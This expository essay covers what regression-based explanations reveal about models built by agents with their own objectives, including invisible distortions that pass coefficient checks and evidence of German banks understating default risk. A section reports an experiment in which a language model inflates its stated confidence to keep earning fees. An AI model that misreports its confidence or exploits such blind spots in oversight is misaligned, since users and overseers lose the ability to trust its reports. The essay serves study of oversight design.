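# What Regression-Based Explanations Can and Cannot Reveal About a Model Built by a Misaligned Agent

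## Delegating a predictive model to an agent with other objectives

A regression-based explanation is a short linear description of a complicated predictive model. An analyst regresses the model's scores for a population of cases on a few chosen variables and keeps the coefficients. Lenders, employers and hospitals use models with too many parameters for anyone to read, so an overseer often has to check a model using a summary like this. But the party that builds the model may have aims of its own and may know in advance which summary the overseer will look at.

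For example, a lender might score loan applicants by how likely they are to repay, using a model that takes in hundreds of items from each credit file. The lender cares about its returns over good years and bad, while its financial regulator cares mainly about what happens to the loans in a recession. The regulator has to judge whether the model is acceptable without seeing it, using only two numbers: the constant and the coefficient from a regression of the scores on a single yes-or-no variable, whether the applicant has defaulted before.

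Economists treat this as a principal-agent problem. The *principal*, here the regulator, oversees the model, which ought to serve the principal's objective. The *agent*, here the lender, designs the model by choosing a *prediction function* f, which turns the characteristics x of a case into a score f(x). An *explainer* e is a rule that turns f into a simpler *report*, written ef. The report is all the principal sees of the model. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) introduced most of this setup and calls the report an "explanation".

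Related work uses the word "agent" in other ways. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) uses it for the AI system itself. In the lending case, the agent is the lender, because the model has no aims of its own. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, treat organisations that make algorithmic decisions as, to varying degrees, agents of the public.

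Blattner and colleagues give two reasons why the principal sees so little. The model may be too complex to communicate, or its maker may want to protect it as proprietary. Cofone and Strandburg are wary of the second reason because a decision-maker can use a claim of trade secrecy to shield choices that serve only itself. A regulator with the legal power can override such a claim, but ordering disclosure of a deep neural network does not make it understandable.

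### What the regression returns

Write x_S for the few variables that the explainer uses, together with a constant. The report is then

ef = the coefficients b that minimise E[(f(x) − x_S·b)²],

where E is the average over the population of cases. In words: among all weighted sums of the chosen variables, the regression picks the one that lies closest to the model's scores, with the average squared gap as the measure of closeness. Nothing requires f itself to be linear. The regression delivers the best linear approximation to whatever f happens to be, and the *residual* is the part of the scores that the approximation misses.

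The regression's dependent variable is the model's score rather than actual repayment, so the coefficients describe the lender's model and give the regulator no direct information about borrowers. They also depend on the applicants used in the regression, so the same model can yield different coefficients on a different pool.

In a regression with one yes-or-no variable, the constant is the average score of applicants without a past default, and the coefficient is the difference between the two groups' averages. Suppose, with made-up figures, that half of all applicants have defaulted before, that 30% hold a home-equity line of credit (HELOC, borrowing secured on the borrower's house), and that the two are statistically independent. Here are two models the lender could build.

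| Applicant | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|
| No past default, no HELOC | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| No past default, HELOC | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Past default, no HELOC | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Past default, HELOC | 0.60 | 0.46 |

Applicants without a default average 0.83 in both models (0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.90 in model A, 0.7 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 0.76 in model B), and applicants with a default average 0.53 in both. The two reports are therefore identical, with a constant of 0.83 and a coefficient of −0.30 on default, although a HELOC raises the score by 0.10 in model A and lowers it by 0.10 in model B.

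### The game

Blattner and colleagues model oversight as a game in which the principal moves first.

1. The principal announces which reports are acceptable. The regulator might, for instance, insist on a constant of 0.83 and a coefficient of −0.30.
2. The agent learns from its training data how characteristics relate to outcomes, and then picks any model whose report is acceptable.
3. The model goes into use and both parties receive their payoffs.

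The agent's payoff is an average gain over cases, E[u(f(x), y)], where y is the outcome. For a lender, the gain could be profit, with a return r on each approved borrower who repays and a loss c on each who does not. Most of the results are for a simpler case in which the agent wants to minimise the average squared error of its predictions. The principal's payoff also depends on f, but through a different formula. *Strategic model design* is the agent's choice of a model that serves its own objective within whatever checks the principal applies.

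The game has no payments, and the principal can influence the agent only through the list of acceptable reports. Two assumptions favour the principal. The agent can shape the model but cannot forge the coefficients, and in the solved version of the game, the principal knows the distribution of the data as well as the agent does. A real regulator may have neither advantage. But a weakness that appears even under these assumptions cannot be due to forged coefficients or ignorance of the data distribution.

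A principal that punishes bad results instead of examining the model can make the agent too cautious. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) gives a small example. A lender chooses between a risky rule that extends credit widely, a conservative rule, and an imprecise rule that only adds noise. The lender's data indicate a two-in-three chance of a good economy, and at those odds both lender and regulator prefer the risky rule. The risky rule earns the lender 6 in a good economy, while the conservative rule earns 4 in a good economy and 1 in a bad one. If the regulator cuts the lender's profit to −6 whenever the result is bad, the risky rule is worth 2 to the lender on average and the conservative rule 3. The lender therefore chooses the conservative rule, even though both parties would have preferred the risky one without the penalty. A milder penalty would fix this example,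 but not every variant of it. Checking the model after training and before deployment avoids the problem because the lender's choice is judged separately from how the economy turns out.

The game is a variation on the delegation problem, whose theory Bengt Holmström set out in a 1978 thesis and a 1984 paper, both summarised by Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025) in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*. The principal names a set of permitted actions, and the agent, who alone knows the state of the world, picks one. Holmström showed that the agent should get more discretion the closer its preferences are to the principal's. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, characterised the best permitted set and found that a simple interval is optimal when preferences are sufficiently aligned. A price cap is a familiar example, in which the regulator is unsure of the firm's costs but can observe its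 price. Amador and Bagwell (2013), in *Regulating a Monopolist With Uncertain Costs Without Transfers*, gave conditions under which a cap is the best the regulator can do.

*Aligned Delegation* (Frankel 2014) analyses a case closer to regression reports, in which an agent makes many decisions at once and the principal does not know the agent's bias. In the 2011 draft (Frankel 2011), a school lets a teacher give any grades as long as the class average is 3.0, which is the number a regression on a constant alone would report. The rule works well if the teacher is uniformly too harsh or too lenient, because once the average is fixed, the teacher and the school agree on who should get which grade. It works badly if the teacher likes to give everyone a B, or to give many A's and many D's. In *Selecting Applicants* (Frankel 2019), a hiring manager may, under some conditions, accept any set of applicants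 with a high enough average test score. Restricting a summary can therefore be good policy, provided that the summary captures the agent's bias.

The school, however, could look up every grade. In classical delegation, the principal lacks information about the world but observes the agent's action, such as a single price. In Blattner and colleagues' model, the principal can know everything relevant about the world and still be unable to observe the action, because the action is a prediction function, which assigns a number to every possible applicant.

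### How principal and agent come to differ

Let f*(x) be the best possible prediction of the outcome for a case with characteristics x. An agent that minimises squared error wants its model f to be as close as possible to f*, on average over its own population. The principal may have a different target, fᴾ, or a different population, and Blattner and colleagues classify misalignment by these two differences.

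*Model shift* means that the principal and agent face the same population but have different targets, so they want different scores for the same cases. In the lending example, a home equity line of credit (HELOC) is a good sign for repayment when the economy does well and a bad sign when it does badly. When the lender scores an application, nobody knows how the economy will do, so the lender weights a HELOC by its average effect. The regulator worries about a bad economy and wants a HELOC to count against the applicant.

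*Covariate shift* means that the target is the same but the populations differ. Suppose a hospital is considering a screening tool that a vendor has tuned to its own sample of patients. Both agree on how a patient's characteristics relate to the disease, but the hospital's patients have different ages and histories, so the hospital cares more than the vendor about accuracy for some kinds of patient. If the vendor can use any function, this difference doesn't matter, because the best score for each kind of patient is the same for both. This holds only if every kind of patient the hospital sees also occurs in the vendor's population, and it ignores errors from limited data. The conflict returns if the vendor may not use, say, diagnosed heart conditions. The vendor must then adjust the remaining coefficients to compensate for the missing variable, and the right adjustment depends on the mix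 of patients.

The remaining case concerns groups. A company delegates the scoring of job applicants to a manager, who wants to predict performance. The company wants that too, but subtracts from its payoff a penalty λ times the difference between the average scores of men and women. This looks like a different sort of disagreement, since it is about averages and not about any one applicant, yet it reduces to model shift. The gap between group averages is itself a weighted average of individual scores, with weights that depend on how likely each applicant is to be a man. Combine it with squared error, and the company's ideal score for each applicant is

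fᴾ(x) = f*(x) − λ · (g(x) − ḡ) / (2ḡ(1 − ḡ)),

where g(x) is the share of men among applicants with characteristics x and ḡ is the share of men overall. Say that scores run from 0 to 100, half the applicants are men, and λ is 2. An applicant whose characteristics are 80% male should then score 1.2 points lower than the best prediction, and one whose characteristics are 80% female 1.2 points higher. The linear penalty is a convenience. Taken literally, it goes on rewarding the company after the gap has closed and reversed. The authors note that a squared penalty is possible and that one can read theirs as a stand-in for a cap on the gap.

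These categories describe objectives, so one industry can supply examples of several. The introduction to the same paper gives a medical example of another kind, in which an insurer fears that a hospital over-predicts heart attacks and so orders needless tests. The insurer and the hospital disagree about the right score for the same patient. *Explanations with a Purpose*, a set of slides from the year before (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2023), uses lending to illustrate all the variants. The regulator may care about the bad state of the economy, about new customers while the lender cares about existing ones, or about the gap between groups.

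### Accuracy, detection and certification

A report can be accurate without detecting much, and can detect a good deal without certifying that the model serves the principal.

*Fidelity* measures a report's accuracy as the share of the variation in the model's scores that the report reproduces. In the made-up lending example, past default accounts for about 91% of the variation in scores for both model A and model B. Most people would call that a good summary. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that an explanation simple enough for a person to follow must be wrong somewhere once the model is complex enough. But the size of the error doesn't show whether the principal would mind it, and in this example the missing 9% contains the whole dispute about HELOCs.

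A report can detect a particular deviation if the agent's making it would change the report. If the lender had reduced the penalty for past defaults from 0.30 to 0.20, the coefficient would have changed. Reversing the sign of the HELOC effect, as between models B and A, does not change the report. Gillis and colleagues make the same point with three lending rules, one risky, one conservative and one noisy. A description of overall behaviour might group the risky and conservative rules together because they resemble each other more than either resembles the noisy one. That grouping is reasonable, but it does not help a regulator who only wants to tell the risky rule from the conservative one.

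A report *certifies* a property if every model with that report has the property. This is far more demanding, since a single model with the same report that lacks the property defeats it. A report can certify some properties and not others. In the lending example, it certifies that the average score is 0.68 and that past default lowers the average by 0.30, but not that a HELOC counts against the applicant.

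Incentives can sometimes make up for what an explanation leaves out. In Gillis and colleagues' example, a better description would let the regulator distinguish the risky rule from the other two. A report of "not risky" would still not show that the lender chose the conservative rule, which the regulator wants in a bad economy, because the noisy rule produces the same report. The regulator would get the conservative rule anyway, since the noisy one earns the lender less in every state. That conclusion depends on both the report and a belief about what the lender wants. If the belief is mistaken, the regulator knows only that the rule is not risky.

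Detection can be useful even without certification. Cofone and Strandburg propose that lopsided error rates, or strong disparities between groups, should create a rebuttable presumption in favour of further disclosure. Using such patterns to start an inquiry rather than settle it seems right, since a model built in good faith could also produce them. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) seek a scheme that drives out every non-compliant provider and keeps every compliant one, using only samples of the model's behaviour. They prove that such a scheme exists only if, among other things, every random mixture of non-compliant behaviours is itself non-compliant. Otherwise, a provider with two non-compliant models can switch between them at random and produce evidence that passes.

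## Strategic choice of models in theory and in banking

A model can serve the principal badly even if the agent did not act strategically. The agent may have made an honest error, such as estimating a default rate from too few loans. The model may overfit, meaning that it reproduces chance patterns in its training data and predicts new cases poorly. Or the principal may have chosen a bad target, such as default within one year when it cares about losses over the whole life of a loan, in which case even a loyal agent would deliver an unsuitable model.

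Strategic model design differs from honest error and overfitting because the agent would have built a different model if its own stakes, or the principal's checks, had been different. Honest errors should be about as common where a low risk estimate saves a lender money as where it saves nothing. Overfitting also harms the agent's own predictions, and more data should reduce it. A strategic bias should grow with the agent's gain from it and shrink where the principal is likely to notice it. A researcher who compares many models can test for this pattern without knowing what anyone at the lender intended.

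### Rewarding one dimension out of two

Economists call the underlying difficulty the multitask problem, and the standard references are Holmström and Milgrom (1991) and Baker (1992). An agent's choice has several dimensions, but the principal can measure only some of them, so it can set rewards and requirements only for those. The agent decides the others according to its own preferences, or neglects them.

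Suppose a bank's risk team has ten days to build a model of the bank's loans to companies. The team spends h days on financial statements and the other 10 − h days on things that are hard to verify, such as how well a firm's managers do their jobs. Let the model's usefulness be h × (10 − h), so that each kind of information is worth more when combined with the other. With no outside reward, the team spends five days on each, and usefulness is 25. Suppose a supervisor who can check only the work on financial statements then rewards each day of it with 4 units. The team maximises h(10 − h) + 4h, which gives h = 7, and usefulness falls to 21. If the reward is 10 units a day, the team spends all ten days on financial statements, and usefulness falls to 0.

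The team in this example has nothing to hide. The problem is worse when the agent has its own interest in the unmeasured dimension. A bank's expected loss on a loan is roughly the probability that the borrower defaults times the share of the loan that the bank then loses. With a default probability of 2% and a loss share of 45%, the expected loss is €0.90 per €100 lent. Suppose the bank wants to report only €0.60, and the supervisor can check the default probability but not the loss share. The bank can report the default probability honestly and understate the loss share as 30%, which gives €0.60.

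### Banks that choose which risk model to show

These examples resemble a real arrangement between banks and their supervisors. A bank must hold a minimum amount of capital, which is money from its shareholders that absorbs losses before creditors lose anything. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank can use its own risk models to calculate how much capital it needs for each loan, and a lower risk estimate reduces that amount.

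In *Regulating a Model*, Leitner and Yilmaz (2016) ask whether a regulator should try to learn everything a bank knows, even if doing so costs nothing. In their opening example, a bank has $1 in cash, $1 of debt and some other assets. It can spend the cash on a project that pays $2 or nothing, and there are four equally likely states of the world.

| State | Chance of success | Value of other assets | Net value of project | Gain to shareholders |
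|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.80 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.20 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The regulator wants the bank to invest only in state 4, where the project creates value. The shareholders also want to invest in state 2. If the project fails there, which happens 60% of the time, creditors recover only 0.30 of the 1.00 they are owed. The creditors' expected loss of 0.42 is the shareholders' gain, and it exceeds the 0.20 of value that the project destroys.

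The bank can build a fine model that identifies the exact state, a coarse model that only separates state 1 from the rest, or both. The regulator has no model of its own. It allows the investment if the project has positive value on average, given what it sees.

Suppose the regulator sees every model the bank builds. With the fine model, the regulator would allow investment only in state 4, and shareholders would gain 0.15 on average. With the coarse model alone, it would allow investment in states 2, 3 and 4, because the project's average value across the three is positive, and shareholders would gain 0.185. The bank therefore builds only the coarse model and also invests in state 3, which neither party wants. The average value created is 0.05.

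Suppose the regulator commits to looking only at what the bank hands over. The bank then builds both models, shows the regulator the coarse one, and privately uses the fine one to stay out of state 3. Shareholders gain 0.205, and the average value created rises to 0.10. Less monitoring makes both sides better off because the bank no longer fears that the regulator will use the bank's best information against it.

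This depends on the numbers. If the bank owes only $0.80, it prefers the fine model even under full monitoring (0.15 against 0.125 with the coarse one), so the regulator should monitor fully. In the general version, the regulator chooses a probability of discovering all the bank's models. A higher probability never leads the bank to produce more information. Full monitoring is still best when the bank gains a great deal from information, since it will produce the information anyway, and when the bank gains very little, since the regulator would have to set the probability close to zero to encourage any extra information. Between these extremes, partial monitoring can be best.

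Leitner and Yilmaz call two assumptions crucial. The first is that the regulator can commit in advance to a level of monitoring but cannot promise to approve an investment it knows to be bad. The second is that a model can group only neighbouring states, so the bank cannot pool good and bad states while leaving out the ones in the middle. Without this restriction, the bank wouldn't need a second model. The coarse model is accurate. The bank misleads nobody about state 1 but leaves out the distinctions that the regulator would use to refuse permission.

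*Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, by Jean-Edouard Colliard, studies a bank that may show the regulator an over-optimistic model. The supervisor can discourage this with audits, but audits are costly. Colliard finds that the supervisor should therefore make capital requirements less sensitive to reported risk than they would ideally be. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a risky loan requires 8 units of capital and a safe one 2, that each unit saved is worth €1 to the bank, and that the penalty for a caught misreport is €12. Passing off a risky loan as safe gains the bank €6, so the supervisor must audit at least half of the time to deter it. If the requirements are 7 and 4 instead, the gain is €3 and auditing a quarter of the time is enough, but capital tracks risk less closely. Colliard also finds that a national supervisor may knowingly tolerate biased models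 when a supranational authority has set requirements that differ from those the national supervisor would choose.

Whether a bank's over-optimism is strategic or an honest error matters for policy. In his job-market paper, *Rational blinders*, Colliard argues that the bank knows better than the regulator which models are correct. A regulator who treats over-optimism as ordinary model error, and responds only with tighter capital requirements, risks encouraging more banks to adopt optimistic models. Colliard explains one way this can happen in a later version for the European Central Bank. Minimum requirements that apply whatever a bank's model predicts lead the affected banks to lend less. Interest rates then rise, which makes lending more attractive to other banks, and some of these adopt optimistic models so that they can lend more.

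### Evidence from German banks

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used German loan data from 2008 to 2012 to test whether banks respond to these incentives. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 adopted the model-based approach. These banks moved their loans to the new approach one portfolio at a time, as the supervisor approved the models. During the transition, the same bank therefore had both *model-based loans*, whose capital requirement depended on the bank's own estimate of the probability of default (PD), and *standard loans*, whose capital requirement did not. The bank estimated PDs for both.

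A probability of default (PD) describes the borrower rather than the loan, so all banks that lend to a firm should arrive at similar figures. Behn and colleagues compared PDs for the same firm in the same year when one bank's loan fell under the model-based approach and another's fell under the standard approach. The PDs for model-based loans were 22% to 29% lower. Correcting the median PD for this gap would raise the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

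Model-based loans had lower PDs than standard loans but higher actual default rates. The average PD was 1.8% for model-based loans and 2.6% for standard loans, while yearly default rates ranged from 2.1% to 3.0% for model-based loans and from 1.9% to 2.6% for standard ones. On a rough calculation, if actual default rates had replaced their PDs, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76% more than they had to hold against the unsecured part of these loans.

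The gap can't be due to model-based loans going to different borrowers, because the comparison is within the same firm and year. An unexpected recession doesn't explain the gap either. A recession would have affected both model-based and standard loans, and the gap persisted in every year of a period that included a downturn and a recovery. PDs for standard loans were close to actual defaults in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards.

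Poor modelling is also an unlikely explanation. The models behind the model-based loans were better at distinguishing firms that later defaulted from firms that did not, which counts against overfitting and inexperience. The PDs could still be wrong, because a bank can rank its borrowers well while setting every PD too low.

A harder objection is that supervisors did not approve portfolios at random, so model-based portfolios could differ from standard ones in some way unrelated to capital. Behn and colleagues answered it by checking where the bias was largest among model-based loans alone. The capital formula is steep at low probabilities of default (PDs) and flatter at high ones, so banks save the most capital by understating the PDs of their safest borrowers. In the quarter of loans with the lowest PDs, the average PD was 0.06% and the actual default rate was 0.53%, almost nine times as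 high. In the other three quarters of the loans, in order of increasing PD, default rates were 4.5, 2.7 and 1.2 times the PDs.

Honest errors would produce part of this pattern, because sorting loans by PD collects the accidental underestimates in the lowest group. But accidental overestimates should then collect in the highest group, and PDs were too low there as well. Comparing banks' PDs for the same firm in the same year avoids this sorting problem. Banks with less capital to spare reported lower PDs, and so did banks that depended more on interest income. Larger banks reported higher PDs, though the authors had no firm prediction about bank size beforehand.

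The bias was larger in new business. By 2010, PDs on model-based loans issued in the year after the reform underestimated actual defaults by about 1 percentage point more than PDs on loans issued the year before. Standard loans showed no such difference. Banks did not noticeably cut the PDs of existing borrowers when a loan became model-based, which a supervisor would have spotted easily. One possible reason for the larger bias in new loans is that banks stopped entering unfavourable but unverifiable information about new borrowers into their models, much as the risk team above neglected whatever the supervisor could not check.

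Another possible reason is competition for borrowers. The bank whose model happens to be too optimistic may offer the best terms and win the loan, so the winning banks' PDs will be too low on average even if every bank built its model in good faith. Behn and colleagues cannot exclude this, but they point out that banks charged more for model-based loans, 8.8% on average against 7.9% for standard loans, and that the difference remained for the same firm in the same year. The loan officers seem to have known about risks that did not appear in the PDs. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the researchers had to infer interest rates from firms' accounts and could do so for only 11,759 yearly loan observations.

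The higher interest rates also have another explanation. Banks could change interest rates freely, whereas overruling an approved model too often would attract the supervisor's attention. If this rigidity were the cause, giving banks more discretion should help. Some banks used an advanced version of the rules in which they estimated the loss share as well as the PD. Their loans had lower capital requirements and higher losses than loans under the simpler version, as one would expect if banks also exploited their estimates of the loss share. The difference was mostly not statistically significant with the full set of controls.

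There is a strong case that incentives shaped the estimates, but a weaker one that bankers deliberately understated risk. The paper states that it is not about outright fraud.

The supervisors had less information than the researchers. They assessed models one at a time, with few defaults in each, and usually compared a portfolio's average PD with its average default rate. A model that is too optimistic about safe firms and too pessimistic about risky ones can pass that comparison, and it saves the bank capital because of the shape of the capital formula. This can only partly explain what happened in Germany, where average PDs were also too low. Supervisors also did not see the interest rates on individual loans. Giving them these rates might help, but Leitner and Yilmaz caution that banks might produce less information if regulators used the rates to set capital requirements.

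Evidence from other countries and other kinds of model is consistent with the German results. Plosser and Santos (2014), whose study Leitner and Yilmaz summarise, compared the PDs that large American banks reported for the same syndicated loan, a loan that several banks make together. Banks with less capital reported lower PDs, and their estimates explained less of the variation in loan prices. Differences between borrowers cannot be the reason, because the loan is the same. The banks with less capital might have worse models, which alone would make their estimates less informative but would not explain why their errors tend to understate risk.

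Behn and colleagues also cite Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) and Berg and Koziol (2017) as confirming their findings in different settings. In *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks*, Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova collected data on the modelling choices themselves and found that reported risk differed systematically with the simulation method, holding period and amount of historical data a bank used. A supervisor may find it hard to object to any of these choices in isolation.

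### AI systems that report their own confidence

The delegated party can also be an AI system. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study a user who can either do a task herself or pay an AI agent a smaller fee to attempt it. The agent knows whether it is likely to succeed and reports high or low confidence. It earns the fee even if it fails. Unlike the lender in Blattner and colleagues' game, which cannot forge its regression coefficients, this agent can make a false report. Concern for its reputation restrains it, because the user may stop delegating after a failure.

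Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in their two-period game. If the user believed that all agents were honest, she would attribute a failure after a high-confidence report to bad luck. Agents that care only about fees would then exaggerate, because they could do so without penalty.

A large language model then played the agent's role and was told its true chance of success on each task, so ignorance could not explain a false report. The 100 situations differed in the user's beliefs about the agent and in the weight on immediate income. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and on 98% of those it would probably complete. In situations where the equilibrium agent would always exaggerate, the language model did so 72% of the time. The payoffs it stated implied that the user would accept a high-confidence report only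 68% of the time, when in fact she always accepted.

In a further experiment, the model judged its own chances on multiple-choice mathematics questions, so that error could be separated from the effect of incentives. Asked directly, the model reported an average confidence of 82% but answered 73% of the questions correctly, so it was overconfident even with nothing at stake. In the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy rose from about 10 to 19 percentage points. Its reports also became less informative. When the model claimed at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% of the time within it.

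The experiments gave a language model an artificial role with explicit payoffs and used a mathematical rule as the user, so they do not show how often deployed systems behave this way. For the game itself, Arghal and colleagues calculate that the model's reporting in the first experiment would make a trusting user lose 68% of what she could gain from delegating to an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how the agent exaggerated could recover only 29% of this loss, because she could discount every high-confidence report but could not tell which were false.

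## What a regression report fixes and what it leaves open

The lender in Blattner and colleagues' game cannot forge its regression coefficients, but many models produce the same coefficients, and the lender may choose any of them. One property of least-squares regression determines how far these models can differ.

### The linear part and the residual

Take any model f and regress its scores on the chosen variables x_S, which include a constant. The regression splits the model into two parts:

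f(x) = x_S·b + r(x).

The weighted sum x_S·b is the linear part, and its weights b are the report. The rest, r, is the residual. Since the coefficients minimise the average squared residual, the derivative of E[(f(x) − x_S·b)²] with respect to each of them must be zero, which gives

E[x_S r(x)] = 0.

The residual averages to zero over the population and is uncorrelated with every chosen variable. Only one set of coefficients has this property, as long as no chosen variable is a weighted sum of the others. Mathematicians call the linear part the *projection* of f onto the chosen variables. Very different functions can have the same projection, just as upright poles of very different heights cast the same shadow when the sun is directly overhead.

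Now suppose the agent changes the model from f to f + d, where d is any function of an applicant's characteristics. Regressing a sum of two functions gives the sum of their coefficients, so the report changes by whatever coefficients a regression of d on x_S would give. These are all zero exactly when

E[x_S d(x)] = 0.

A distortion d that meets this condition is an *invisible distortion*, because it leaves the report unchanged. Models A and B in the first lending example differ by such a distortion. Moving from A to B adds 0.06 to the score of every applicant without a HELOC and subtracts 0.14 from the score of every applicant with one. Among applicants with a past default, 70% gain 0.06 and 30% lose 0.14, so the average change is zero. The same holds among applicants without a default.

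If d is invisible, so is any multiple of d. The report therefore does not limit the size of a distortion, and any limit has to come from elsewhere, such as a rule that scores must lie between 0 and 1. A larger sample does not help, because the two models have the same coefficients in the whole population.

Ten yes-or-no characteristics can occur in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, or cells. If every cell occurs in the population, a model amounts to a list of 1,024 scores, one per cell. A regression on a constant and five of the characteristics returns six coefficients, which impose six equations on those scores. The agent can still change the model in 1,018 independent directions without changing the report. Using all ten characteristics would leave 1,013. Each variable added to the regression removes one direction, while each yes-or-no input added to the model doubles the number of cells. The regression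 would need 1,024 terms to determine every score, and the regulator would then be reading the entire model cell by cell.

The number of directions, 1,018, is a poor measure of danger, though, because the agent may have no interest in most of them, and a single one can be enough to defeat the principal's purpose.

### What the agent does with the residual

Blattner and colleagues work out which of the permitted models the agent will choose. Write fᴬ for the model it would build without any check, bᴬ for the coefficients of that model and rᴬ for its residual. Suppose the principal insists on coefficients bᴾ. Their Proposition 1 states that an agent who minimises squared error then delivers

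f̂(x) = x_S·bᴾ + rᴬ(x).

The principal gets the linear part it asked for, and the agent keeps the residual it would have chosen anyway.

The proof is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. Minimising squared prediction error amounts to getting as close as possible to fᴬ, with closeness measured by the average squared difference. Any model that passes the check has the form x_S·bᴾ + r(x), where r is uncorrelated with the chosen variables. Its distance from fᴬ is

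E[(f(x) − fᴬ(x))²] = E[(x_S·(bᴾ − bᴬ))²] + E[(r(x) − rᴬ(x))²].

Squaring the sum also produces a cross-term, twice the average product of x_S·(bᴾ − bᴬ) and r − rᴬ. This term is zero because the first factor is a weighted sum of the chosen variables and the second is uncorrelated with all of them. The agent cannot change the first term on the right, since the principal has dictated bᴾ. It can reduce the second term to zero only by setting r = rᴬ.

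The argument requires that the agent can add any weighted sum of the chosen variables to a model it can build. This barely restricts the agent in practice. In their credit-scoring exercise, Blattner and colleagues build the constrained models by subtracting a finished model's regression on the chosen variables from that model and adding the regression the regulator wants. A lender could pass the check in the same way without retraining its model.

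Their illustration has two independent yes-or-no variables with means of 0.5 and 0.3, and the coefficients below are made up to fit it. Let x1 be 1 for an applicant who has never defaulted and x2 be 1 for an applicant with a HELOC. The lender wants

fᴬ(x) = 0.70 + 0.20(x1 − 0.5) + 0.10(x2 − 0.3),

while the regulator, who worries about a recession, wants the same formula with −0.10 in place of +0.10.

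| Applicant | Share of applicants | Lender's preferred score | Regulator's preferred score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past default, no HELOC | 35% | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Past default, HELOC | 15% | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| No past default, no HELOC | 35% | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| No past default, HELOC | 15% | 0.87 | 0.73 |

A regression on x1 gives a constant of 0.60 and a coefficient of 0.20 for both models. Yet the models differ by 0.20(x2 − 0.3). The average square of this difference is 0.20² × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.0084, so the root-mean-square difference is about 0.09. The standard deviation of the lender's scores is 0.11, so the two models' scores for an applicant typically differ by almost as much as the lender's scores vary across applicants.

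The regulator cannot make up for this with the coefficients it controls. Its loss, like the lender's, splits into a term for the linear part and a term for the residual. Demanding the coefficients of its preferred model brings the first term to zero, but the second stays at 0.0084 whatever it demands. The check still helps if the parties also disagree about the overall level of risk. For example, if the lender wanted an average score of 0.75, the check would bring the average back to 0.70 and reduce the regulator's loss by a further 0.05² = 0.0025.

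This result depends a good deal on the assumption that the lender minimises squared error. Suppose instead that the lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.60 and cares only about who is approved. Among applicants with a past default, its preferred model gives 0.67 to those with a HELOC and 0.57 to those without, so it rejects those without. Now suppose the regulator demands that the average score after a past default fall from 0.60 to 0.50. A lender that minimised squared error would take 0.10 off both scores, and the applicants with a HELOC would drop to 0.57 and lose their loans. The lender that cares only about approvals would keep these applicants at 0.67 and cut the score of those it already rejects to about 0.43, which meets the demand without changing any decision. The regulator could respond by regressing the approval decisions instead of the scores. Blattner and colleagues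 expect this version of the game to give similar results to the one with squared error, but they do not solve it.

### Averages that the report can certify

Regulators often care about an average, such as the mean score of HELOC holders or the gap between men and women. Any such average can be written as E[w(x)f(x)] for some weights w. For the mean score of HELOC holders, w(x) is 1/0.3 for each holder and 0 for everyone else.

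The report certifies an average of this kind if all models with the same coefficients have the same average. When the agent may use any function, this is true only if w is a weighted sum of the chosen variables.

One direction is simple. If w(x) = x_S·c for some fixed numbers c, then w is uncorrelated with the residual, and

E[w(x)f(x)] = E[(x_S·c)(x_S·b)].

The right-hand side contains only the coefficients and the distribution of the chosen variables, both of which the principal knows.

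For the other direction, suppose w is not a weighted sum of the chosen variables. Regress w on them and call the remainder v. Since v is uncorrelated with the chosen variables, it is an invisible distortion. If the agent adds t·v to the model, the coefficients stay the same but the average changes by t·E[v(x)²]. Since t can be any number, the average can take any value. So without further information, the report either fixes an average exactly or places no limit on it.

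In the running example, a regression on x1 fixes the mean score of applicants with a past default and of applicants without one, but not the mean score of HELOC holders. A regression on both x1 and x2 would fix that too, but not the mean score of HELOC holders with a past default. The weights for that mean involve the product of the two variables, so the regression would have to include the product as a variable.

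A limit on scores narrows the range somewhat. Applicants without a past default average 0.80, and 30% of them have a HELOC. If no score can exceed 1, the other 70% contribute at most 0.70 to that average, so the HELOC holders contribute at least 0.10 and their mean score is between 0.33 and 1. The regulator wants a mean of 0.73 and the lender wants 0.87, both well inside this range.

Economists know this problem in another form. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, study a researcher who wants to estimate the effect of a treatment but cannot observe some of the variables that influence both treatment and outcome. Many such effects are weighted averages of a regression function. The researcher has to use a "short" regression that leaves the unobserved variables out, and the paper proves that the resulting error is

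E[(g − g_s)(α − α_s)].

The difference g − g_s is what the short regression misses about the outcome, and α − α_s is what it misses about the weights. For a regulator, these correspond to the residual r and the remainder v. The true average equals the figure computed from the coefficients plus E[r(x)v(x)].

Both errors must therefore be present and correlated to cause bias. Chernozhukov and colleagues describe an unobserved variable that accounts for all of the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome but causes no bias, because the two errors are uncorrelated. By the same reasoning, a regression that reproduces a model badly may still give the right figure for a particular average. They call the correlation between the errors the degree to which the unobserved variable is adversarial. They use the word figuratively, but an agent that designs its own model can choose the correlation.

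### When a passed check means alignment

Proposition 1 gives the condition under which the whole model, and not just one average, matches the regulator's target fᴾ. The delivered model combines the principal's linear part with the agent's residual, so it equals fᴾ exactly when the principal would have chosen the same residual. This means the principal's and agent's targets may differ only by a weighted sum of the chosen variables.

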